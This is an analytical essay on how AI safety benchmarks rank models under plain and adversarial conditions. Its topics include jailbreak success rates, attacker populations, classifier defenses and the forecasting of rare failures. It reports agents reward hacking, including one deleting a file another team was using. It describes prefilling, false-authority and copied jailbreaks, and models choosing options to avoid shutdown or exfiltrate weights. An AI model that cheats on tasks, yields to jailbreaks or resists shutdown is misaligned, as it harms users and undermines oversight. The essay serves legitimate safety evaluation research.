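On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines plain requests, harmless requests and attacks. Four of its five parts, FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA, come from public evaluations. The company built the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether a model's refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026).

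The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or the abuse of children. It leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgment. The score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight because the harms are serious.

The weighting can put a model that refuses fewer harmful requests ahead of one that refuses more. If $r$ is the refusal rate on harmful requests, $c$ is the compliance rate on harmless ones and $w$ is the weight on refusals, a simple weighted average is

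$$I = w\,r + (1-w)\,c$$

Suppose the weight on harmful requests, $w$, is two thirds. A cautious model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 92.7. A more permissive model that refuses 95% and answers 95% scores 95, although it complies with five times as many harmful requests. The cautious model would score higher only if $w$ were above 0.79.

Both scores are valid, since a model that refuses a fifth of harmless requests is much less useful. But a regulator worried about weapons might prefer the cautious model, so they would need the refusal rate as well as the index.

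The index also doesn't fully separate plain tests from adversarial ones, because FORTRESS, the apparent basis of FORTRESS-AA, is itself adversarial. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes 500 prompts that experts wrote to get past safeguards in areas relevant to national security and public safety. According to Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for the test, each of these prompts has a harmless counterpart to check for over-refusal. A model that does well on the four public parts has therefore probably resisted some handwritten attacks, which would make its rank on those parts more similar to its rank on AA-Safety-Adversarial.

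Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. This matches what an attacker could do with each kind of model. A closed model can therefore rank above an open one because of its filters, even if their refusal training is equally good. Artificial Analysis calls the index a starting point and plans to add more sophisticated attacks.

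### Cheating and safeguard breaks in the same models

Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests some models both for resistance to attackers and for how they behave when nobody is attacking. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons, how often one gets help with biological weapons, and how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior known as reward hacking. The front page gives all three rates for three models released in November 2026.

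| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Runs with cheating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The three models come in the same order in every column. Their rank correlation would be 1, but that would mean little because two unrelated orderings of three models match by chance one time in six. Two of the models are also both made by OpenAI and probably share much of their training. Gray Swan has tested 54 models on each of the weapons benchmarks and 20 on cheating. A correlation over every model with all three scores would be much more informative.

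*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more cheating rates. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheating rates were 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

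FAR.AI's jailbreak prices split the same four developers the same way. Its search found cheap universal jailbreaks for a Google model and an xAI model but none for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. This is evidence that the rankings agree, but the two organizations tested different models, and picking the two higher-ranked developers at random would produce the same split one time in six.

Google's agents cheat more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but its newest Gemini models are among the most resistant to prompt injection. Faisal reports that the leaderboard "flips" on this test.

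The two rankings partly agree at the bottom of the table, however. Attacks succeeded on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, the worst result that Faisal mentions. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, lists open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst for cheating. In Gray Swan's November jailbreak competition, Nemotron was the easiest of 24 models to break, at 11.4% of attempts, and GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest, at 0.3%.

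The 94.3% figure is also not comparable with the one-attempt figures in the table. Faisal describes it as a share "of 15 attempts", which can't be literally true because no whole number of successes out of 15 gives 94.3%. It is more likely the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 17% chance.

### Differences between topics and differences between measures

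Gray Swan's two kinds of test differ in subject as well as in whether anyone is attacking. A model could do well on one and badly on the other because its developer put more safety work into chemical weapons than into cheating. MLCommons avoids this problem by using the same prompts with and without jailbreaks.

Models can rank differently on two measures of average-case behavior, even when neither involves an attack. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, compared with 4.1% for the newer Opus 5.5. But Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on plain harmful requests.

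The two measures agree more clearly in OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, where Astra did better both on ordinary agent tasks and against cyber jailbreaks. OpenAI changed Astra's training at several stages, from the choice of training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. It also strengthened protections against misuse because Astra was much better at hacking. A developer improving both average-case behavior and worst-case robustness at once is probably a common reason the two rankings agree.

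### When small differences are noise

Much larger sets of models have both kinds of score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* contains results for 81 models on 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as violence and self-harm. The lab's *Anthropic Red Team* covers the same 81 models on 995 prompts from past conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model. Its *XSTest* adds 450 prompts that check for over-refusal. The lab has released the result for every prompt, so anyone can calculate how closely the rankings agree.

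The lab marks all three tests as saturated, which makes the ranking of the top models unreliable. If one model fails 1% of the time and another fails 2%, then on 100 requests the safer model has a 61% chance of failing less often, a 21% chance of tying, and an 18% chance of failing more often. Two such models could easily swap ranks between the plain and adversarial tests without any real difference in how they respond to attacks.

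Gray Swan's scores have wide margins of error as well. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5's cheating rate of 4.1%. The interval is too wide to establish the model's exact place among the top seven, but it is far below the rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two measures will therefore tend to agree more across the whole range of models than among the leaders.

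The adversarial prompts in the Stanford collection also come from attacks on earlier models, and every model receives the same ones. If the two rankings agreed on this collection, that would show that models that refuse blunt requests also tend to refuse old attacks. Attackers who adapt their prompts to each model could still produce a different ranking.

### Refusals that depend on wording

Refusal training can improve a model's score on plainly worded harmful requests more than its resistance to attack. A model trained on examples of harmful requests may learn to recognize their typical wording better than the harm behind them. If one model refuses 99% of plainly worded requests and 70% of reworded ones, while another refuses 97% and 90%, the first ranks higher on the plain test but lower under attack.

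*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly ran four tests across two scenarios on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four chatbots refused at first but later gave information that the GAO judged viable for planning attacks. An evaluator who stopped at the first refusal would have given them all a perfect score. The results don't rank the chatbots, but they show that a first refusal can be a poor predictor of later responses.

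The reverse is also possible. If a developer trains a model heavily on disguised requests about weapons and leaves its handling of everyday topics unchanged, the model's rank would rise on a weapons jailbreak test and stay the same on a broad test of plain requests.

### Capability and resistance

Some researchers expected more capable models to become harder to jailbreak because they would recognize attempts to manipulate them. Davies compared models from a competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Gray Swan, plotting each model's robustness against its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly more robust, with an $R^2$ of 0.097.

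$R^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity that its straight-line relationship with another accounts for. Here capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness between models, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. Safety training, filters, chance and other factors account for the other 90%. Davies contrasts the small effect of capability with the roughly fortyfold increase in jailbreak time between two leading models, which he attributes to deliberate investment by developers.

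Capability could affect a model's rank on the two measures differently. A more capable agent should misunderstand fewer instructions and make fewer harmful mistakes, which would improve its average-case behavior even if its resistance to attack stayed the same. Greater capability can also help an attacker, because the model can follow an encoded request that a weaker one wouldn't understand.

The competition data support only part of this explanation, because they show that resistance rises slowly with capability but not how quickly ordinary behavior improves. Davies also calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safeguards, so even the weak correlation might overstate how much capability alone helps.

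### A filter that changes mainly one measure

Filters can greatly change how models rank under attack while hardly changing how they rank in ordinary use. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* distinguishes safeguards inside the model, such as refusal training and the removal of dangerous training data, from safeguards around a deployed model, such as monitoring and access control. A developer can add the second kind without changing how the model itself responds.

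Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, are a well-documented example. The "constitution" is a list of allowed and forbidden content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model uses the list to generate thousands of example prompts and responses, including translations and known jailbreak styles. Anthropic trains two classifiers on these examples. One screens prompts, and the other checks each response as the model generates it and can stop it partway through.

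Anthropic tested the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in a sample of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%.

Suppose a rival model behaved slightly better than Claude in ordinary use and had an attack success rate of 50% on the same prompts. Claude would be behind on both measures without the classifiers. Adding them would put Claude far ahead under attack, but it would still be slightly behind in ordinary use.

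An average that includes refusals could make the classifiers look harmful. If one conversation in 10,000 were a jailbreak attempt of this kind, the classifiers would lower the overall rate of harmful responses by about 0.008 percentage points. If the 0.38-point rise in refusals is accurate, they would add about 47 refusals for every harmful response they prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse the prevented responses would have been than an unnecessary refusal.

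The version in which human attackers found no universal jailbreak is different from the version with the low refusal rate. In a bounty program with rewards of up to $15,000, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early prototype, and nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic opened a less restrictive version to the public in February 2025. Four of 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

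Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. It evaluates each response together with the conversation that led to it, which helps catch harmful answers that look harmless by themselves. A small classifier that uses the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier that needs more computation. This design takes about a fortieth of the computation needed to run the second classifier on every exchange.

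The new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing and about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. If the new system stops as many attacks as the original, the earlier example would involve about 6 refusals for each harmful response prevented, instead of 47. Improvements like this reduce a well-defended model's penalty on usefulness-weighted scores, so they should bring the two rankings closer together.

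Constitutional Classifiers protect against jailbreaks only on the subjects they were trained on. A jailbreak test about fraud or harassment would show little of their benefit, so a model that ranks first on biological weapons could rank much lower on that test. A model's rank can also change when someone invents a new attack, as the UK AI Security Institute did against the original classifiers.

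## Who attacks AI models in practice, and how should that count?

How much a new attack matters depends on how many people will use it and what they want. The attacker population is the mix of people who try to misuse a model, from curious users testing its limits to intelligence services. A worst-case score measures how the model performs against the most capable of them, and a test of plainly worded requests how it performs against the least persistent.

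### Curious users and copied prompts

Conversation logs are the broadest source of evidence on casual misuse. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) covers 2.2 million conversations, mostly from general chat services, with some from hacking events. The study counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic, and as a failed one if it rated only the user's messages as toxic. By this rule, about 5% of the conversations were jailbreak attempts, and a third of those succeeded.

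The attempted attacks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations. Creo and colleagues compared the two in 36 ways, using measures such as vocabulary and predictability, and found negligible differences in 33. They conclude that most users never get beyond modest sophistication.

However, toxicity is a crude sign of a jailbreak, because an insult that gets an insult in reply counts as a success while a polite request for bomb-making instructions doesn't count as an attempt. The 5% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many users want help with something dangerous.

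Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, studied deliberate jailbreaks. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public collections, and 1,405 of these were jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared a jailbreak only once. Twenty-eight accounts kept working on their prompts for more than 100 days and produced an average of nine jailbreaks each, so 3.5% of the accounts wrote roughly 18% of the jailbreaks.

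Far more people could copy these prompts than wrote them. One Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaks had about 13,500 members, but only 183 accounts posted a jailbreak there. The five most effective prompts in the collection succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them had been online for more than 240 days.

### Criminals and state groups

Developers' threat reports describe people with more serious aims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes cases of romance scams and covert influence operations. Some of these attackers use AI much as an office worker would. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to do its existing work more efficiently and with fewer errors.

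Other attackers hand over much more of the work to AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it. A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose operators were undergraduates, targeted about 50 organizations. A lone French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform.

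Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an operation no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse and gave each a risk score based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the possible damage. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of its variation. Claude graded each attacker's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and errors in those grades could have weakened the correlation.

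The highest-risk accounts stood out because they used the model inside networks they had already broken into. Only 6.5% of the accounts used it to move between machines, while 67% used it to develop malware. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise.

Criminals can also use stolen access keys to make more attempts than they could afford. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. An attacker with stolen keys doesn't pay for attempts and loses little when a developer disables a key, so a high cost to jailbreak a model may deter attackers less than it appears to.

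### Attackers who never appear in the data

Threat reports show that each kind of attacker exists, but not how common each kind is. A developer can report only the people it catches. Let $w_t$ be the true share of attackers who belong to type $t$, and $d_t$ the probability that the developer catches one of them. The share of that type among the attackers it catches is

$$\hat w_t=\frac{w_t\,d_t}{\sum_u w_u\,d_u}$$

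where the sum in the denominator covers all types $u$. Suppose that 10% of attackers are skilled, and that the developer catches 5% of the skilled ones and 50% of the others. Skilled attackers will then make up only 1.1% of those it catches.

Published reports can distort the picture in the opposite direction, because companies write about unusual cases. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse". Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because the records had enough detail about what each attacker did, which probably excluded people who asked one question, got a refusal and left.

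Investigators who start from victims can find some attackers that developers miss. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Gemini and on incident response by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. In May it described a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. But investigators may not be able to tell whether an intruder used AI, and someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any developer.

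Researchers can also recruit people and watch them try to jailbreak a model. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 participants with different kinds of expertise wrote jailbreaks. This method removes the bias toward people who get caught, but it can't show how many people would attempt a jailbreak without being asked.

### A score weighted by attacker type

With an estimate of the attacker population, an evaluator can combine results for different attackers into a population-weighted score:

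$$R_{\text{pop}}(f)=\sum_t w_t\,\text{ASR}_t(f,B_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the share of harmful goals that come from attackers of type $t$, $B_t$ is their budget, and $\text{ASR}_t$ is their success rate against model $f$ within that budget. The shares add up to 1.

Two hypothetical models face two types of attacker. One type makes a single plain request and gives up if the model refuses. The other makes up to 100 attempts.

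| Model | Success with one plain request | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| P | 2% | 10% |
| Q | 0.5% | 70% |

If $s$ is the share of goals that come from persistent attackers, the two scores in percent are

$$R_P = 2(1-s)+10s = 2+8s$$

$$R_Q = 0.5(1-s)+70s = 0.5+69.5s$$

Model P is safer when its score is lower:

$$2+8s<0.5+69.5s \quad\Rightarrow\quad s>\frac{1.5}{61.5}\approx 2.4\%$$

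If persistent attackers account for 1% of goals, Q is safer, scoring 1.2% against P's 2.1%. If they account for 10%, P is safer, scoring 2.8% against Q's 7.5%. Someone choosing between the models only needs to know whether $s$ is above or below 2.4%.

Even that can be hard to establish. Suppose the persistent attackers are the skilled ones in the detection example. A developer who counted only the attackers it caught would estimate $s$ at 1.1% and choose Q, but the true share is 10%, which favors P.

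Counting messages instead of goals would cause the opposite error. If 1,000 people had one harmful goal each, 24 persistent attackers among them could send 2,400 messages in total while the other 976 people sent one each. The persistent attackers would then account for 71% of the harmful messages but only 2.4% of the goals.

Q's persistent attackers must have found better prompts than the plain request, which succeeds 0.5% of the time. Repeating that request 100 times would give them at most about a 39% chance of success, but they reach 70%. Other people might be able to reuse the prompts they found.

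### The case for realistic attackers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that researchers should base their threat models on real attackers. They criticized papers on image classifiers for assuming that an attacker must start from a given picture and change it almost invisibly. One of their counterexamples is a person illegally streaming a boxing match who has to get past software that detects copyrighted video. Viewers of pirated streams don't mind visible changes, so real pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and a defense against tiny pixel changes would not stop them.

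Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to base the attacker's goals on real systems and to give at least one convincing example of a situation where their rules would apply. They also want the attacker to face meaningful limits but still be able to do damage. A realistic attacker isn't necessarily weaker. The pirate, for example, has more freedom than the papers allowed.

For language models, Boreiko and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose limiting the attacker to reasonably fluent text. They measure fluency by perplexity, which is high when words follow each other in unexpected ways. For a text of $T$ tokens, it is

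$$\text{PPL}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{i-N+1},\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of token $x_i$ given the $N-1$ tokens before it. An N-gram model estimates this probability by counting sequences in a large collection of text. A perplexity of 100 means each token is about as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens.

Boreiko and colleagues found that the most effective attacks tended to have much higher perplexity than real text. Filtering out high-perplexity text takes little compute, and it lowered the attack success rate even when the researchers adapted their attacks to the filter. A developer that tests only attacks below the filter's perplexity limit can concentrate on those that this simple defense would not stop.

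Setting realistic limits on attacks can also direct effort to where it prevents the most misuse. If thousands of people try the same public jailbreak, blocking it probably prevents more harmful responses than defeating an attack that only a few laboratories can run. But a limit on perplexity restricts only the text, so a novice can still paste in a fluent jailbreak that took an expert weeks to write.

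### When novices copy an expert

FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, shows how little effort copying an attack can take. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report that the model refused every plainly worded harmful request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three attacks that need no expertise in machine learning, and success rates were 98% to 100% in every domain.

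| Attack | Attacker's time | What the attacker controls | Overall ASR |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Copied public jailbreak | 15 minutes | The user's message | 100% |
| False claim of authority | 45 minutes | The message and standing instructions | 99.6% |
| Text placed at the start of the response | 150 minutes | The message, instructions and start of the response | 99.6% |

Someone had written the public jailbreak for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media. It worked on V4-Pro unchanged. Experts developed the other two attacks, so a novice might need longer than the stated times, but anyone who found the public jailbreak could have used it.

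Plain requests to this model never succeed and the public jailbreak almost always does, so the model's population-weighted score is roughly the share of harmful goals that come from people willing to look for a jailbreak. If that share is 20%, the score is about 20%, even though the model passed the test of plain requests perfectly. An evaluator could have found this weakness without an unusually strong attacker.

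Kimi K3.1 Pro is a similar case to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In November 2026, according to a summary on FAR.AI's page for its researcher Lukas Struppek, it almost always refused direct harmful requests but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of them when the tester wrote the opening of its answer. The same short opening worked in every domain.

When attackers copy someone else's discovery, their success rates rise, so the population-weighted score can't treat those rates as fixed. Suppose persistent attackers account for 1% of goals, and model Q is safer than P, with a score of 1.2% against 2.1%. One of these attackers then publishes a prompt that works on 60% of requests to Q, while the best public prompt for P works on 8%. If another 5% of goals come from people who use these prompts, Q's score rises to 4.2% and P's to only 2.4%, which makes P the safer model even though neither model has changed.

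Some attacks, such as Best-of-N, spread less easily, and developers of hosted models can block a public jailbreak. Shen and colleagues found that 71% of the shared prompts had success rates below 10% after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

### When attackers switch models

An attacker whom one model refuses can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of all AI models together therefore depends largely on the weakest capable ones that attackers can reach. If an attacker tries $m$ models and succeeds on model $j$ with probability $p_j$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

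$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-p_j)$$

With success rates of 1%, 1% and 90%, the attacker succeeds 90.2% of the time. Making one of the two strong models completely secure would lower this to 90.1%.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. For example, one Russian-linked influence operation apparently used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. Using several models doesn't prove that refusals made the attackers switch, since they may have chosen each model for what it did best.

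Attackers who switch to a less protected model may also get less capable help. An evaluation of Kimi K3 by US and UK government institutes, published by NIST, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping develop software exploits. But in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Safeguards on the leading models therefore still protect against misuse that only those models make possible, at least until less protected models catch up.

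Some attackers try hard to get the strongest model. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

### When one attacker does most of the harm

The population-weighted score counts every success equally, so a thousand crude phishing emails outweigh one plan for a biological weapon. An evaluator can correct this by multiplying each type's success rate by $H_t$, the average harm from one of its successes:

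$$R_{\text{harm}}(f)=\sum_t w_t\,H_t\,\text{ASR}_t(f,B_t)$$

Suppose a success by a persistent attacker does $H$ times as much harm as a success by someone who asks once. Model P is then safer than Q when

$$\frac{s}{1-s}>\frac{1.5}{60H}$$

If $H$ is 1, the threshold is still 2.4%. If $H$ is 100, the threshold falls to about 0.025%, or one goal in 4,000. If $H$ is 10,000, the threshold is one in 400,000, and nobody could establish from logs of detected misuse that persistent attackers are rarer than that.

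For catastrophic harms, this is a strong argument for judging a model mainly by its most capable attackers. But $H$ is usually a guess, and a large enough guess makes every other attacker irrelevant. The right value of $H$ also depends on how much the model's help would add to what the attacker could already do. If a state laboratory could do great harm without a chatbot, a jailbreak would cause little of that harm.

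### The jailbreak tax

A successful jailbreak produces text, and the text may be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when someone jailbreaks it:

$$\text{JTax}=\frac{\text{BaseUtil}-\text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the share of questions the model answers correctly when there are no refusals to overcome. JailUtil is the share it answers correctly among those the jailbreak got it to answer. If BaseUtil is 90% and JailUtil is 45%, the tax is 50%.

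Nikolić and colleagues used math and biology questions with known answers because bomb-making instructions are hard to grade, and they trained or instructed models to refuse these questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead reworded math problems to be about subjects such as bombs, which triggered the model's own refusals. To check that the rewording had not made the problems harder, they also wrote versions about harmless subjects such as unicorns, and kept only the questions the model could answer in that form.

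Jailbreaks with similar success rates differed greatly in how much they reduced the model's accuracy. PAIR and TAP, in which a second model rewrites the prompt, reduced accuracy on math by as much as 92%. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying had little effect on accuracy. The model had therefore kept its abilities after learning to refuse, and some attacks interfered with them.

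If jailbreaks made models much less capable, that would protect the public even when safeguards fail, but this loss of capability seems to shrink as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of which used ciphers, on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the much more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning effort. Zhu and colleagues found that weaker models often failed to decode the question. In FAR.AI's test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also kept nearly all its ability.

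The two papers disagree less than their headline numbers suggest. Zhu and colleagues used only jailbreaks that need no second model, which excluded PAIR and TAP, the attacks with the largest jailbreak tax in the earlier work. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result. Multiple-choice questions also allow lucky guesses, which can hide some of the loss. But the methods were the same for every Claude model, so they don't easily explain why the stronger models lost less.

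Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack on filters described earlier, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's filter, depending on the model. A single run produced 135 pieces of text that could go in front of any question, so an expert could give novices a jailbreak that leaves the model nearly as capable as before.

Jailbreaks may still reduce performance more on long tasks than on short ones. In a preliminary test on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, several jailbreaks reduced performance on an agentic task by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on this loss of performance when arguing that a model is safe to release.

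### What novices can do with the answers

Even a correct answer helps only someone who can use it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modeled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

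Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, and so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates was 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

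The results suggested a modest benefit from AI. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A combined analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

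Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, which made their work easier than a real attacker's. But the models are now more than a year old, and a trained biologist might have got more help from them.

AI helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to more than 17%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. Good answers to biology questions evidently don't guarantee success in the laboratory, where much of the work depends on manual skill.

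In hacking, fewer steps separate the model's output from the harm, because an agent can carry out the attack itself. Anthropic reports that suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group, using Claude, went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

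## Does the worst case matter when nobody is attacking?

A model can do serious harm even if none of its users intend any, because popular models answer so many requests that very rare failures happen regularly. If a model fails once in a million requests and receives a billion requests a day, it fails about 1,000 times a day. A test of 10,000 requests would find no failures 99% of the time.

How much those failures matter depends on their severity. A thousand rude replies would be a small problem for a service of that size, but a thousand deleted databases would be serious, and some failures would be unacceptable even if they happened only once.

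A service that handles a billion requests a day must have a failure rate below about 1.4 in 100 trillion to keep the chance of even one such failure over ten years below 5%. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 200 trillion tests without a failure, almost 60 times as many requests as the service would handle in the ten years.

Heavy traffic also narrows the gap between the average and the worst case. If $n$ requests $x_1,\dots,x_n$ come from the request distribution $D$, the expected harm rate of the most failure-prone one is

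$$R_n(f,D)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le n} h(x_i)\Big]$$

When $n$ is 1, this is the average-case risk. As $n$ grows, it approaches the highest harm rate of any request that ordinary users send. In the earlier example, where the model always fails on one request in 10,000, it is 0.01% for one request, 63% for 10,000 and almost 100% for 100,000, even though no user is looking for the request that fails.

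### Forecasting from the most failure-prone requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a test too small to contain any. They measure the harm rate $h(x)$, which they call the elicitation probability, for every request in the test. This rate shows how close a request came to causing a failure, whereas a single response shows only whether the model failed. They then use the highest rates in the test to predict the highest rate in a much larger set of requests.

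Let $Q(n)$ be the harm rate that one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The method converts each harm rate into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln h)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of the share of requests above a score $s$ falls in roughly a straight line:

$$\ln \Pr[\psi(x)>s] \approx as+b$$

The slope $a$ is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to $1/n$ and converting the score back into a harm rate gives

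$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}, \qquad k=-\frac{1}{a},\quad C=e^{b/a}$$

Suppose the one-in-100 harm rate is one in a million, and the one-in-1,000 harm rate is one in 10,000. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, and under the formula it is multiplied by the same two thirds with every further tenfold increase in requests. The forecast harm rate for the most failure-prone request is therefore 0.2% among 10,000 requests, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

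Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without refusal training wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability that any one request in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would produce a particular harmful response. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. Since 72% of the new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority of large misses must account for much of its average error. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. The new method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

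Another experiment, which involved no attempt at misuse, used up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordinary jobs in fields such as sales and medicine. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid shutdown or move its weights or other important information elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option under any set of instructions were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When no instructions in the small sample had made the harmful option the more likely one, the error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The advantage was therefore small in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what an agent does.

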